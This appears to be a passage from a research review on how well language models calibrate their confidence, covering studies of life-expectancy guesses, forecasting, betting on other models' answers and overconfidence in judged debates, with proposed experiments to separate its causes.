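Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' confidence in their preferred answers averaged 88%, and 79% of those answers were correct. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance test, but almost all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

Those tests differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed LifeEval, in which the question stays the same. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability, so the comparison doesn't depend on luck. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they were too cautious, with an average confidence of 80.5%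 and a true probability of 92.0%.

This is the hard-easy effect within a single kind of question. It was strongest in Claude 3 Haiku, whose overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for each point of added difficulty, as it would for a model that always stated the same confidence.

*Beyond Confidence (2026)* derived an estimate of success from each model's rating of the effort a task required, then subtracted the model's accuracy. This difference was higher on the hard tasks than on the standard ones for all 12 models. For the GPT model, the estimate exceeded accuracy by 1.5 points on the standard tasks and 25.7 points on the hard ones.

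The hard-easy effect could explain part of the overconfidence in debates, where a typical debater has an even chance of winning. Linear interpolation between the two LifeEval results gives a stated confidence of about 57% when the true chance is 50%. Debaters initially put their chances of winning at 64% against a copy of themselves and 73% against a different model, so something else probably contributed. The effect also doesn't explain why confidence escalates during a debate, because debaters win half of their debates on average whether they give their estimates early or late.

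It suggests that a strong model might be underconfident against weak opponents. For example, a debater that wins 90% of such debates might state only an 80% chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen paired some models with opponents that had similar records, which would have removed many of the one-sided debates where this underconfidence could appear.

Reasoning models did much better on LifeEval than other models. Their average confidence was 53.5%, against a true probability of 54.2%, while the other models averaged 66.5%, against a true probability of 52.8%. Reasoning models had no such advantage in the software experiment, and they had the highest opening win estimates in the cross-model debates. One explanation is that a model can estimate a LifeEval probability from life expectancy statistics, but has no comparable statistics for a debate.

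### Evidence of underconfidence

Recent models err in different directions when they forecast. In *rTaste* (2026), agents designed small research experiments and forecast whether a specified event would occur in each. On average, the probabilities from Muse Spark 1.3 and three OpenAI models (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) were too high, while those from Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low. These results are evidence against assuming that every current model is overconfident. They don't show that the Claude models would underrate their chances in a debate, because the events were not necessarily successes for the agent.

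The agents had no clear advantage in forecasting their own experiments. A model that saw only the written plans and the research paper they started from was about as accurate as the agents. The average forecast of six such models had a Brier score of 0.179, better than the agents' 0.192. This suggests asking several models that did not take part in a debate to read the transcript and forecast the verdict.

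In *Beyond Confidence*, the Claude model's stated confidence was 2.5 points below its accuracy on standard tasks, while the other 11 models overstated their accuracy by 10 to 41 points. The direction of the error could also depend on the question asked. The larger Llama model's stated confidence was 25 points too high, but the estimate based on its effort ratings was 12 points too low.

FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes forecasts in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to discount its own reasoning. One question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The model correctly worked out an expected turnout of 1.34 million from earlier elections, but it called the ratio it had used unstable and put the chance of turnout above 1.3 million at 25%. More than two million people voted.

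These examples come from an audit of 130 of the model's worst forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's worst forecasts would include low probabilities for events that happened, so the audit cannot show that the model was underconfident on average. One example points to overconfidence instead. The model gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8% by the end of the year, but it fell by only about 5%. The forecasts also concerned world events, in which the model had no side to defend.

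### Larger bets on other models

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) tested whether the size of a bet can indicate a model's confidence. For each of 100 mathematics and logic questions, three models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) predicted whether each of six other models had answered correctly. In half of the runs, they also bet imaginary coins on their predictions at even odds. Accuracy was 81.5% with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

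Bet size was much more informative. Predictions with bets of up to 1,000 coins were correct 73.9% of the time, and those with bets between 10,001 and 40,000 were correct 89.1% of the time. Of the 170 predictions with bets above 40,000, 168 were correct.

Part of this relation may come from the design. A model made 150 bets per round and could not bet more coins in total than it had. The average bet could therefore be at most about 6,700 coins in the first round but about 29,000 in the last, because the models had won so many coins by then. Accuracy rose from 75% to 87% over the same rounds as the models learned from the results. Larger bets would therefore have been right more often even if the models had bet the same amount on everything within a round. This cannot explain why the very largest bets were right far more often than the last round's average.

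The largest bets may still reflect knowledge of which models were strong rather than which answers were correct. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, and the other two got 22% and 38% right. Always predicting each model's more common result would have been right 86% of the time, more often than the models' own predictions were.

The models in this study bet on other models' answers and had no answer of their own to defend. The result supports using bets to measure a model's confidence, but it doesn't show that a debater would bet well on its own chances of winning.

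### Doing well and doing better than the opponent

A debater can judge the quality of its own speech accurately and still misjudge its chance of winning. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: thinking one's performance better than it is (overestimation), wrongly thinking oneself better than others (overplacement), and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate (overprecision). A win probability mainly concerns placement, since it depends on how a debater compares with its opponent.

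In people, overestimation and overplacement often go in opposite directions. Moore and Healy explain that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. Suppose everyone expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone scores 1. A participant might estimate 2 for themselves and, knowing less about the others, 3 for them. The participant overestimates their own score but wrongly thinks they did worse than everyone else. If the quiz is so easy that everyone scores 9, the same participant might estimate 8 for themselves and 7 for the others, and wrongly think they did better.

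In one study that Moore and Healy cite, students gave themselves an average 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on native Amazon plants. If both students in a pair say 6%, their probabilities add up to 12%. The debaters made the opposite mistake, and their probabilities added up to well over 100%.

Language models can write a competent speech fairly easily, so the theory could explain high opening estimates. Suppose two speeches both deserve 8 out of 10. Each debater correctly rates its own speech at 8 but gives its opponent's unseen speech a typical score of 6, so it predicts a win.

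The same theory implies that opening estimates should fall, perhaps below 50%, when the debate is unusually hard for both models. Confidence should also fall once a debater reads a strong speech from the other side. In the cross-model debates, however, confidence rose by almost five points after debaters read their opponent's opening. Not having read the opponent's speech may therefore explain why debaters' opening estimates are too high, but not why they become more confident.

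People can overrate themselves even against someone they know to be their equal. UCLA Anderson Review describes a survey of competitive players with official skill ratings, in which average-rated players expected to win six out of ten games against an opponent with the same rating. This is close to the 64% chance of winning that models stated at the start of a debate with a copy of themselves.

There is little evidence on how language models rate themselves against others. The closest test is the role-playing experiment by Xu and colleagues, which compared three models' estimates of their own results with the estimates they gave when playing an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The "other person" was always the same model playing a part, and its accuracy was similar in every role, so the differences in its estimates show stereotypes about people, not a tendency to underrate a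 real opponent.

Models can also rely too much on other models. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, agents rarely rejected a specialist model's help with astronomy questions, even though their own underlying model was better. They may have treated the specialist as more knowledgeable, or may never have checked how well they could do alone. Describing a debater's opponent as "highly skilled" had no comparable effect on the debater's opening confidence.

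A more direct comparison is under way in Don Moore's study *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, described on the Social Science Prediction Platform. People and models guess how others answered a survey, then estimate their own and others' performance. The platform collected predictions of the results until 30 November 2026, and a search in December found no published results.

The coding and quiz results so far suggest that models tend to overrate their chances on tasks they often fail. They are weaker evidence that debaters will know which debates they will win, because a debater, unlike a model working on a fixed programming task, also has to predict what an opponent and a judge will do.

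Whether a model becomes more confident during debates doesn't reliably predict whether it will do so on quizzes either. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model whose average confidence did not rise in the cross-model debates, but it raised its estimate after the university quiz. Claude 3.5 Haiku lowered its estimate after both quizzes, but became about 12 points more confident during its debates with itself.

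### Explanations and their tests

Prasad and Nguyen suggest several causes of debaters' overconfidence, mostly drawn from earlier research. One is training on human preferences, which may reward models for sounding certain. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested a broader version of this idea outside debate by comparing models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The tuned models were less calibrated, and the chat format made this worse because the models were more confident in their own text.

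This is good evidence that training matters, but instruction tuning involves more than human preferences. The effect of tuning may also depend on what developers reward. FutureSearch suggests that pressure against overconfidence could make a model too cautious, and in *rTaste*, forecasts by different developers' models err in different directions. A direct test for debate would be to give the same finished transcripts to a model's tuned and untuned versions and compare their forecasts of the verdict.

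No published test isolates the effect of the advocate's role in a judged debate. Xu and colleagues' results show that a role can change stated confidence, but their roles did not require the model to argue for a side. Another of their experiments suggests that producing an answer can also raise confidence. GPT-4o estimated how many of ten expert-level chemistry questions it could get right, either while answering them or without answering. Its average calibration error was 30.6 points when it answered and 16.1 when it did not. Prasad and Nguyen asked debaters for their first estimate only after the opening speech. Asking some debaters before they write the speech would show whether writing it raises their confidence.

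Prasad and Nguyen also point out that the average opening estimate of 73% is close to the 70% that people often associate with words such as "probably". A model might therefore state a number around 70 out of habit. Asking half of the debaters for their chance of losing would test this. If those debaters also answered about 70%, the number would reflect habit more than a judgment about the debate.

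The explanation that debaters neglect their opponent has the most direct support from debates, because their confidence rose much less over a debate when a prompt asked them to consider how the opponent could win. But the prompt also asked them to think about why they would win, and they still began by giving themselves a 67% chance of winning. The result therefore can't show whether debaters overrate their own speeches or fail to consider how good their opponent's speeches are.

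Asking each debater to score both sides' speeches before giving its win probability would help separate these errors. If a debater scored the speeches equally but still gave itself a 75% chance of winning, it would be neglecting the opponent's quality in its forecast. If it consistently scored its own speeches higher than independent judges did, the error would already be in its scores.
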